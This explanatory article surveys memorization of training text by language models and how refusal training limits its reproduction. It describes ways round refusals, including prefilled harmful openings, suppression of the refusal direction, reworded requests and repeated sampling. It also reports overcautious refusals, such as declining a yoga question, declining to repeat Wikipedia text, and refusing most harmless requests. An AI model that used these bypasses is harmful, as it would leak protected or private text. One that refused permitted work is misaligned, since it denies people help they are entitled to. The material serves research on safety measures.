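# Refusal training and the reproduction of training data by language models

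## What does it mean for a model to have memorized a text?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It learns from an enormous collection of writing, including web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, facts and style. But every large model also memorizes some of its training text and can reproduce it nearly word for word. This text can include copyrighted novels, paywalled journalism and people's private details. Developers try to keep such text from reaching users, and one of their main tools is refusal training, a late stage of training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Someone who asks a chatbot for a chapter of a recent bestseller, for example, may get an apology and a summary instead.

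The issue became a public dispute in December 2023, when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper had given GPT-4 the openings of *Times* articles, and the model had continued some of them for hundreds of words with only scattered differences from the original. OpenAI answered that the *Times* had manipulated its prompts, and described regurgitation as "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero." *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a law-review essay written partly in response to the case, argues that the two sides were arguing about different things because they had not agreed on what "memorized" meant.

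### How prediction can store a passage

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fifty tokens are about 37 words of ordinary English. A model's weights are billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm goes through the training text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales gives "time" the highest probability after "once upon a." To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

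This training procedure does not distinguish between a general pattern and a particular sentence. If the same paragraph appears on a hundred websites, each appearance raises the probability of its second half given its first half, until the model predicts each token from the preceding ones with near certainty. The model can then produce the paragraph by ordinary generation, even though it contains no text file of the paragraph and researchers can't yet identify the particular weights responsible.

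Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes memorization more likely. Their models are now outdated (the largest had 6 billion weights), but the experiment is still the clearest on the subject. They took passages from the training data of the GPT-Neo family, supplied the opening of each, and counted how often the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised this rate by 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the data, but often reproduced those with hundreds of copies. Removing duplicates therefore helps, though the models still reproduced some passages with just a few copies.

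A longer opening also increased the share of test passages that the largest model completed, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450. The extra tokens narrow down which text the model is continuing, without changing its weights, so a model may reproduce a passage after a page of opening but not after one sentence. A failed attempt with a short opening is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text.

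Those percentages come from a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately loaded with repeated passages, so they don't describe the training data as a whole. The researchers estimate that the 6-billion-weight model memorized at least 1% of its full training data. To check whether bigger models are just better at guessing, they also tested GPT-2, which is similar in size to one of the GPT-Neo models but was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for that GPT-Neo model. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

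How often a text appears relative to the size of the whole training collection predicts memorization better than the raw number of copies does. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that were alike except that one of each pair was also trained on inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They found that a model memorizes a password better when it appears once in a small collection than when it appears once in a large one. They recommend diluting sensitive text in more data and placing it early in training.

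### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has "memorized" a training text when someone could reconstruct from the model, by whatever means, a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text. Engineers would say that the weights encode the text and can give it very high probability. Memorization is a property of the model, so a model can have memorized a text that it never outputs. "Regurgitation" is the model's output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. "Extraction" is regurgitation that a user intentionally causes.

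This bears directly on OpenAI's complaint about manipulated prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen put the same complaint as a joke: stare at a toothpick in exactly the right way, convert its measurements into letters, and you can find today's *New York Times* on it, so why not sue the toothpick company? The joke works because all the information is in the instructions for staring. In the *Times* examples it was not. The prompts held the openings of articles, and what came back was the continuation, which had to come from somewhere. Cooper and Grimmelmann's answer is that it came from the weights, since a user can draw out only what training has put in. (Whether that makes the model itself a "copy" in law is a separate question for the courts.)

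Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition excludes much of what people loosely call memorizing. A model that retells a novel's plot in new words, or imitates its author's style, has learned from the book without reproducing it. They admit that the boundary is partly arbitrary, because someone has to choose how close "near-exact" is and how long a "substantial" part must be. Researchers have mostly settled on a length of 50 tokens.

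### The 50-token test

The usual test for memorization splits a 100-token stretch of the training data in half. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, lets it continue by choosing the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the next 50 match the original. The test suits base models, which have only been pretrained and continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot is more likely to reply to the passage than to continue it. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, a plain-language guide to these methods, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe 50 tokens as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence.

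Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorization because a good model will often predict a few words correctly in a text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and, as a negative control, 5,000 passages from entries dated after the data was collected. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages. The control gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent memorization could be luck or predictability. With 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. That rate came from a single control match, on text the model had probably seen elsewhere.

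A memorization test can be unsound even if the model reproduces a long passage. A capable chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph will do so perfectly, however long the paragraph is and whether or not it was in the training data. If researchers ran this test only on famous books, it would seem to show total memorization. Cooper and colleagues tried it on 3,000 training texts and 3,000 others and got the same success rate for both, so the test provided no evidence of memorization.

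The arithmetic shows why 50 exact tokens are so hard to produce by chance. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has the same probability, this is just that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Average tries to see it once |
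|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | fewer than 2 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | about 200 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | less than one in a quadrillion | more than a quadrillion |

A model that predicts the next token correctly half the time is doing very well on unfamiliar prose, but it will still essentially never reproduce a 50-token passage. Some words in a real passage are easier to predict than others, but few can be hard. For the model to have even a 0.1% chance of reproducing the passage, at most three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1, and if three do, the other 47 must be certain.

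The same formula gives researchers a finer measure than pass or fail. They can run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of each token. The result is how often the model would produce the passage if repeatedly given the same opening. For example, given the opening of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, produces the exact continuation about one time in seven. The usual test counts this as a failure because the single most probable continuation ends in an ellipsis where Fitzgerald has a period.

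### What measurements of books found

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe today's products. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. The researchers tested a 100-token window starting at every tenth character of each book, and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

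Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B's average extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91%. The same model's result for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was under 0.4%.

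Models of similar size also differed on the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, about 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, against roughly 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek's 67B model. Training choices presumably explain the gap, since size can't, but the developers haven't published enough to show which ones. Some of the low scores also partly reflect the short opening used as a prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of opening to nearly 80% with 800.

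The controls suggest that an opening this long does not make a model reproduce just any book. For a novel published after Llama's training had ended, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even a trillionth of the threshold, however long the opening was.

These tests prompted the model with real text before each passage, so they don't show that it can reproduce a whole book from a single prompt. Cooper and colleagues tried this with the most memorized case. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the entire 304-page book. The result scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capitals. The researchers call this an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the other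 books they tested, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that models keep only statistical traces of their training text.

### Counting near misses

Exact matching rejects a copy that differs by one comma, which makes little sense if the concern is a leaked email or a pirated chapter. But a 50-token passage has trillions of close variants, too many to check individually. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) searched only the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. The search can miss some variants, so the totals are lower bounds.

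For the *Gatsby* sentence above, the probability rises from 14% for the exact wording to at least 72% when near misses are counted. Counting them also raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate on text from after its training stayed close to zero. The gap between exact and near-verbatim counts widens as models grow. In tests of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages failed the exact test but passed the near-verbatim one on the smallest model, and 1,606 did on the largest. About 80% of those 1,606 could not have been reproduced exactly under the sampling method used, typically because of something like a space beside a dash.

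More memorization doesn't always mean more practical risk. In their study of first principles, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a later book by the same author. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3% of the book would come out exactly within 100,000 tries per passage, or 18.7% with near misses allowed. Some of the remaining passages were so improbable that producing them at a thousand tries a second would take several times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that someone could realistically extract.

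### Between the weights and the user

The researchers made all of these book and Wikipedia measurements directly on base models. A commercial chatbot is a larger system built around a model, and Cooper and Grimmelmann list several points at which its developer can intervene. An input filter can reject a request before the model receives it. Refusal training, part of what developers call alignment, changes how the model itself responds to the request. An output filter, a separate piece of software, can check the finished text and block it before the user sees it. Developers can also use a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before every user's message, to tell the model not to reproduce copyrighted text.

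A system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and only adds text to its input. An output filter can block a passage whatever request produced it, but it must be able to recognize the passage, and Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a filter built on machine learning would probably have to train on the works it protects. Filters and system prompts stay on the developer's servers. When a company releases a model's weights for download, whoever runs the model can leave both out, and refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the weights.

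## What does refusal training change, and what does it leave in place?

Pretraining stores memorized passages in a model's weights before refusal training begins. The base model can also already refuse requests, though not reliably. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three older base models with no safety training, and the models refused between 16% and 48% of them. Refusal training makes refusals far more common and ties them to certain kinds of request.

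### Examples first, then preferences

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect sample conversations, some of which pair a request with a polite refusal, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of each token in the sample answer. This is the same next-token training as in pretraining, but on a much smaller set of chosen text. The recipe for *Olmo 3*, a family of open models, is public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the mix contains 2.1 million examples on many subjects. About half a percent of them (10,957) come from CoCoNot, one of the safety collections in the mix.

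The next stage is training on preferences. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people or another model judge which are better. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the researchers sampled three answers to each harmful request. When one was a refusal and another was unsafe, they kept the two as a pair with the refusal marked as preferred. The Olmo 3 recipe has 150,000 preference pairs on all subjects, 2,203 of them from CoCoNot.

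OpenAI made this approach well known with InstructGPT, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In the classic version, a second model learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score, called the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method now widely known as DPO.

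Most of the effect of refusal training may come from the sample conversations used in supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested public checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate for the ordinary chat version was 3.0%. It rose again after DPO, and the finished model ended at 3.9%. The stages used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method, but it does show that later stages don't always make a model safer.

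### The price of moving away

If reward were the only goal, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually charge it for moving away from the earlier model. Rafailov and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the old model, which is normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the models agree exactly. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes this change.

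This problem has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Both probabilities are for one complete answer to one particular request. The exponential turns a difference in reward into a multiplier, so if one answer earns β more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results of the multiplication must still be divided by their total to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

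That total is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when one answer is compared with another:

new(A) / new(B) = old(A) / old(B) × exp((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays exactly where it was.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a passage that the old model has memorized. The old model gives the passage with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.001, and gives some other answer with probability 0.399. The reward for refusing is 10β higher than for any other response.

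The refusal's weight is now 0.001 × exp(10), or about 22.03. The passage and everything else keep their weights of 0.6 and 0.399, so the total is about 23.03. Dividing by the total gives 95.7% for the refusal, 2.6% for the passage and 1.7% for everything else. The table shows the same calculation for other rewards.

| Extra reward for refusing | Refusal | Passage | Passage's share of answers that aren't refusals |
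|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| 5β | 12.9% | 52.3% | 60% |
| 10β | 95.7% | 2.6% | 60% |
| 15β | 99.97% | 0.018% | 60% |
| 20β | 99.9998% | 0.00012% | 60% |

At 10β, the chatbot declines 24 times out of 25, which looks like a dramatic change to the user. It still gives the passage 2.6% of the time, which is 26 times the 0.1% threshold at which Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted from a base model. Someone who sent the same request 100 times would have about a 93% chance of getting the passage at least once. Larger rewards make the passage very rare, which is real protection on this request. However, the last column stays the same throughout, so if something makes a refusal unlikely without changing the relative odds of the other answers, the passage is again the most likely answer.

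The example assumes that the reward treats the passage like any other answer that isn't a refusal. Developers can make the passage less likely by giving it a lower reward, for instance by making it the rejected answer in a preference pair. If its reward were 5β lower than that of the other non-refusals, its share of non-refusals would drop from 60% to about 1%. This only works if the pairs include the passage or the reward model can recognize it, and a large model may have memorized a great many passages. Even then, the passage's probability can't reach zero, because the formula multiplies the old probability by a positive number.

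### Declining is not forgetting

Refusal training rewards a model for its responses, so the model can get the reward by declining to reproduce a text, without forgetting it. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", grants that keeping a model from answering is often enough when the aim is only to control its output. But the training text can still have a latent influence on such a model. Unlearning, which is meant to remove that influence, is a different kind of training with its own problems.

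Some evidence of this pattern comes from outside memorization. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested what models know about different cultures at successive stages of training. On the most sensitive questions, the 32-billion-weight OLMo model refused more at each stage, but the answers it did give became no less accurate. Averaged across models, the accuracy score on those questions rose from about 0.48 for base models to 0.66 for finished ones. Part of that rise may have come from models declining questions they would have got wrong. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training erases knowledge.

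### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes where ideal training would end, but real training may stop well short of that point. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to train a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with DPO, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests held back for testing. The paper concludes that developers should check what a model writes instead of trusting the training metrics. A one-billion-weight model with little safety data is an extreme case, and the Olmo 3 figures show that refusal training can work far better.

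Developers also disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods for training on problems with checkable answers drop it to allow larger changes, in which case the formula no longer applies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it, with a corrected estimate of the KL term. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps it, but periodically replaces the old model with a recent copy of the new one.

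The effect of such replacements accumulates. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), repeating the ideal solution k times, with a fresh reference each time, is equivalent to dividing β by k. In the worked example, a second round would raise the advantage from 10β to 20β. The passage's probability would fall from 2.6% to about one in 800,000, but it would still make up 60% of the non-refusals.

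The formula also omits the effect that training on one request has on the answers to others. It handles each request separately, as if the model kept a table with an answer for every possible input, but the same weights serve all requests. No formula gives the size or even the direction of this effect.

### Requests the training did not cover

Developers can only reward refusals on the requests they include in training, but they hope the behavior carries over to other requests of the same kind, and it often does. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reviews evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, but its experiments on models of that time show that the training can fail to carry over to a simple rewording in the same language.

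A model can reproduce memorized text without being asked for it. The tests on base models used only the opening of a book or an article as the prompt. A developer who trains a chatbot to decline "give me chapter one" has trained it on one kind of input. Whether the chatbot also declines to continue a page of the novel, or to quote at length while discussing it, depends on how far the training generalizes.

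### Recognizing protected text

A model also needs some sign that it should refuse a request. A request for help with a burglary is plainly suspicious, but a request for three paragraphs of a novel may be an infringement or entirely lawful, and the novel's text often doesn't settle which. *SHIELD* (2024), a study of copyright safeguards, explains that protection depends on factors such as the publication date and the author's nationality and lifespan. Many works published in the United States between 1924 and 1977 have 95 years of protection if someone properly renewed the copyright. Two novels from the same year can therefore differ in copyright status because only one publisher filed for renewal.

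*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that when GPT models were asked to repeat text from Wikipedia, whose license allows copying, some replies declined, citing "length and copyright policies." The same models complied with many longer requests, so the researchers doubt that this was the real reason. Such an overcautious refusal does little harm, but it suggests that the model was reacting to how the request looked rather than to the legal status of the text. A model with this weakness could also reproduce a protected passage when the request looks innocent.

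### The first few words

Researchers have also tried to locate the mechanism behind refusals inside a model. Most of this work uses harmful requests, such as asking how to break into a house, so applying the findings to requests for memorized books or private details requires extrapolation.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

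They then made the base models begin their answers with a refusal. Without it, Llama's base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma's 85.4%. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot," the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Less effective openings still brought both rates below 17%. The models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could prevent most harmful answers by changing only how an answer starts.

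Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of Llama's chat and base models at every token of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two models was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterward, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. These rates are for a 2023 model, and developers have had time to respond since then.

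For a memorized passage, the shortcut could be to lower the probability of only the first token. In the earlier example, each of the passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, and the model reproduces the whole passage 61% of the time. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the rest unchanged, the passage appears only about 0.06% of the time, which would pass the 0.1% test. But once the first token is in place, the other 49 still follow 61% of the time.

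Refusal training affects only the early part of an answer, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the data. People who write sample refusals don't write half of a harmful answer and then break off. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, also explain mathematically why training has less effect on the later tokens of a refusal. Training changes a prediction most when the prediction is uncertain. Once an answer has started as a refusal, the base model already predicts much of what follows, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Measurements on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B supported this explanation. Both models' predictions became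 markedly more confident after the first few tokens, in refusals and in harmful answers. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that the training signal concentrates on early tokens under all the usual training methods.

If Lyu and colleagues are right, memorized text could be an especially difficult case. Their proof assumes that the model becomes nearly certain of each next token. The probabilities they measured in ordinary prose settled at around 0.5, but in a strongly memorized passage the probabilities can be close to 1. Using such a passage as a rejected answer would then produce very little change after its opening words. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

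### A direction for refusal

Refusal also corresponds to a recognizable pattern in a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average points for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In every model, they found a single direction in this space that strongly affected refusals.

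Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

Disabling refusals had little effect on the models' other abilities, which is more relevant to memorization. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. The only consistent loss was on a test of truthfulness, where its score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. If refusal were closely tied to the model's knowledge, removing it would probably do more damage. However, Arditi and colleagues didn't measure memorized passages, and they warn that their results may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might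 be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

Later work has found that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions for different categories were often far apart, but strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Suppressing the safety direction nearly ended refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. The study had no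 separate category for protected text, so its results can't show whether copyright refusals share the safety direction or have a partly separate basis.

Yu and colleagues looked for individual components instead of directions. In each of their three base models, they found a set of less than 1% of the components they examined that could produce refusals by itself. Removing that set raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from between 33% and 48% to about 90%. When they repeated the search on one model, they found different sets that worked equally well and overlapped by only 26%. Refusal seems to use a small part of the model, through several overlapping routes. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' main result, though not with their title.

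Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it also appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment that found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, just before the answer begins. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this separation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They built simple classifiers that use a chat model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these classifiers, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, many of which refused less after fine-tuning.

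At the end of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held up. So the information that a request was harmful was still there, but less of it reached the point where the answer starts. Cao and colleagues note that a classifier can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Their classifiers also detect harmfulness, and a request for a chapter of a novel may not register as harmful.

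### Attempts at deeper refusals

If refusals are shallow because of the training data, different data should deepen them. Qi and colleagues tested this by retraining Llama 2 with 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. When they again supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the retrained model gave harmful content in 2.8% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 42.1% to 57.0% before. General quality fell slightly, with judges preferring the original model's answers to a reference model's 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. Later training on harmful examples still overcame the retrained model's refusals, though less easily in several cases.

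Newer methods have extended the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a version of DPO that presents its training material in stages. This version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports large differences from the base model throughout the answer on safety questions but only small ones on ordinary tasks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the request before committing to an answer. The changes from training are concentrated around that decision and fade afterward, so the method relies heavily on the assessment being right.

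It may also be possible to start safety training earlier, during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text. The resulting base model failed on 1.01% of a set of attacks, compared with 9.89% for a model trained without the reflections. The failure rate without them was already fairly low, so this is a modest test.

Deeper refusals could stop a memorized passage only if something partway through signaled that the text is protected. Harmful answers do produce a signal inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer, although it appears at the special markers that introduce the assistant's turn and hardly at all in the words of the answer. A page of a thriller contains no comparable signal, unless the model has some internal sign that it is reciting.

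Deeper refusal training has limits even for harmful content. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful span in the middle of an answer can make a model stop refusing, even after a long and proper refusal. The model's tendency to continue existing text works at any position. The researchers propose training models to recover from such interruptions wherever they occur, and their first version of this training improved resistance to them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses refusal's reliance on a few internal components by training a model to refuse while its existing refusal mechanism is switched off, so that it has to develop another.

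No refusal training method has proved clearly best. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning and a form of preference training on three open models. No method met all three of the paper's goals: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and refusals that developers can correct with small, targeted edits.

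## How well do instructions to refuse work on plain requests?

A plain request names a work or a person and asks for the text outright, such as the lyrics of a particular song, the first page of a novel, or someone's home address. Refusals are most likely to work on these requests because the user has said what they want, so the model doesn't have to detect that it is about to recite something, and because the request probably resembles the ones the developer used in training. In tests from 2024, the best models refused nearly all such requests. It is less clear how much copying those refusals prevented and how many harmless requests the models also refused.

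### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) requires the models to respect creators' intellectual property while trying to be helpful. If a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, the model should decline to give them in full and offer to discuss the song's themes. If a user asks for a news article behind a paywall, it should decline to bypass the paywall and ask what the user wants to know.

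The privacy rule covers private or sensitive details "even if the information is available somewhere online." A model may give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal cell number. OpenAI also lists needless refusals as violations, such as refusing to share the mayor's office contacts or a list of real estate agents in a Texas city. The model may translate or summarize restricted text that users paste in, but if they give only a title or link, it may not supply the text.

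Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German page for a system prompt written in English, contains a stricter rule on copying. Claude must not reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles "in whole or in part," including a chorus or a last line. After declining a request, it should also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline if unsure.

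Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared this prompt with the one for the previous model, Fable 5, and found that the passage was new. Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics.

Anthropic's rule is stricter than copyright law. Under the 95-year American term, lyrics from 1929 and 1930 are also free to copy by 2026. The exemption mentions only lyrics and poems, so a model that followed it literally would refuse to quote a paragraph of Dickens. Anthropic seems to have accepted more needless refusals to reduce copying. OpenAI's rule sets no length limit, and the model in its sample reply refuses only to give the "full lyrics," which leaves room for a short quotation.

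These documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a framework for how the company wants its models to behave, so the Spec isn't evidence of how often they do.

### Where a refusal comes from

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually can't tell whether the refusal came from refusal training, the system prompt or a filter, because the refusals can look identical. But these safeguards protect different products and fail for different reasons.

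A rule in a system prompt works only where the developer includes that prompt, whereas a trained refusal is part of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's published prompts are for its website and mobile apps, and updates to them do not apply to the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. A researcher who tests Claude through the API therefore tests it without the lyrics rule, unless they add one. Even in the apps, Claude receives instructions that aren't in the published prompt, such as the ones Willison found about ending conversations.

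A rule in the prompt also depends on training, because the model has to follow the developer's instructions even when a user asks for something else. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports tests where the two conflicted. The now outdated o1 followed the system message 78% of the time, and the older GPT-4o 68%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate against users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The tests differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but failure to follow these instructions is clearly a much smaller problem than it was.

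Instructions in a system prompt can add to the effect of training. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. That comparison covers harmful requests in general, with no result for copyrighted text.

Refusal counts can be misleading when a filter produces some of the refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, explains that prompts flagged by Anthropic's safeguards never reached the model. API users got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and in the company's coding tool evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had written what. The article isn't about copyright, but someone testing for copied text could likewise attribute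 a filter's refusals to the model's training.

Some safeguards combine these methods. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 mentions an "ip_reminder," one of several messages that the company may send to the model when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The name probably refers to intellectual property, though the prompt doesn't give the reminder's wording. With such a reminder, software detects a possible problem, but the model still writes the answer.

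### What developers measure

The *o1 System Card* describes a test in which OpenAI asked the o1 models to regurgitate training data and counted a refusal as the correct response. The models scored "near or at 100%." OpenAI also ran these prompts on o1-preview, an earlier version, and found no improper regurgitation in the reasoning summaries shown to users, which could also reveal training data.

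This is good evidence that OpenAI's training produced the behavior it wanted on the requests it tried. But the company describes the test in only three sentences and doesn't say how many prompts it used, which works they asked for or how they were worded. The scoring is also weak, because a model that refused every request, even one for a Shakespeare sonnet, would get a perfect score.

OpenAI measured needless refusals separately, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The o1 model answered 93% of the harmless requests in the company's standard set. Developers need to measure both unsafe answers and needless refusals, because the safety score alone can favor the worse model. In a companion test with images, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time and o1 did so 96% of the time, but GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless requests,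 compared with 96% for o1.

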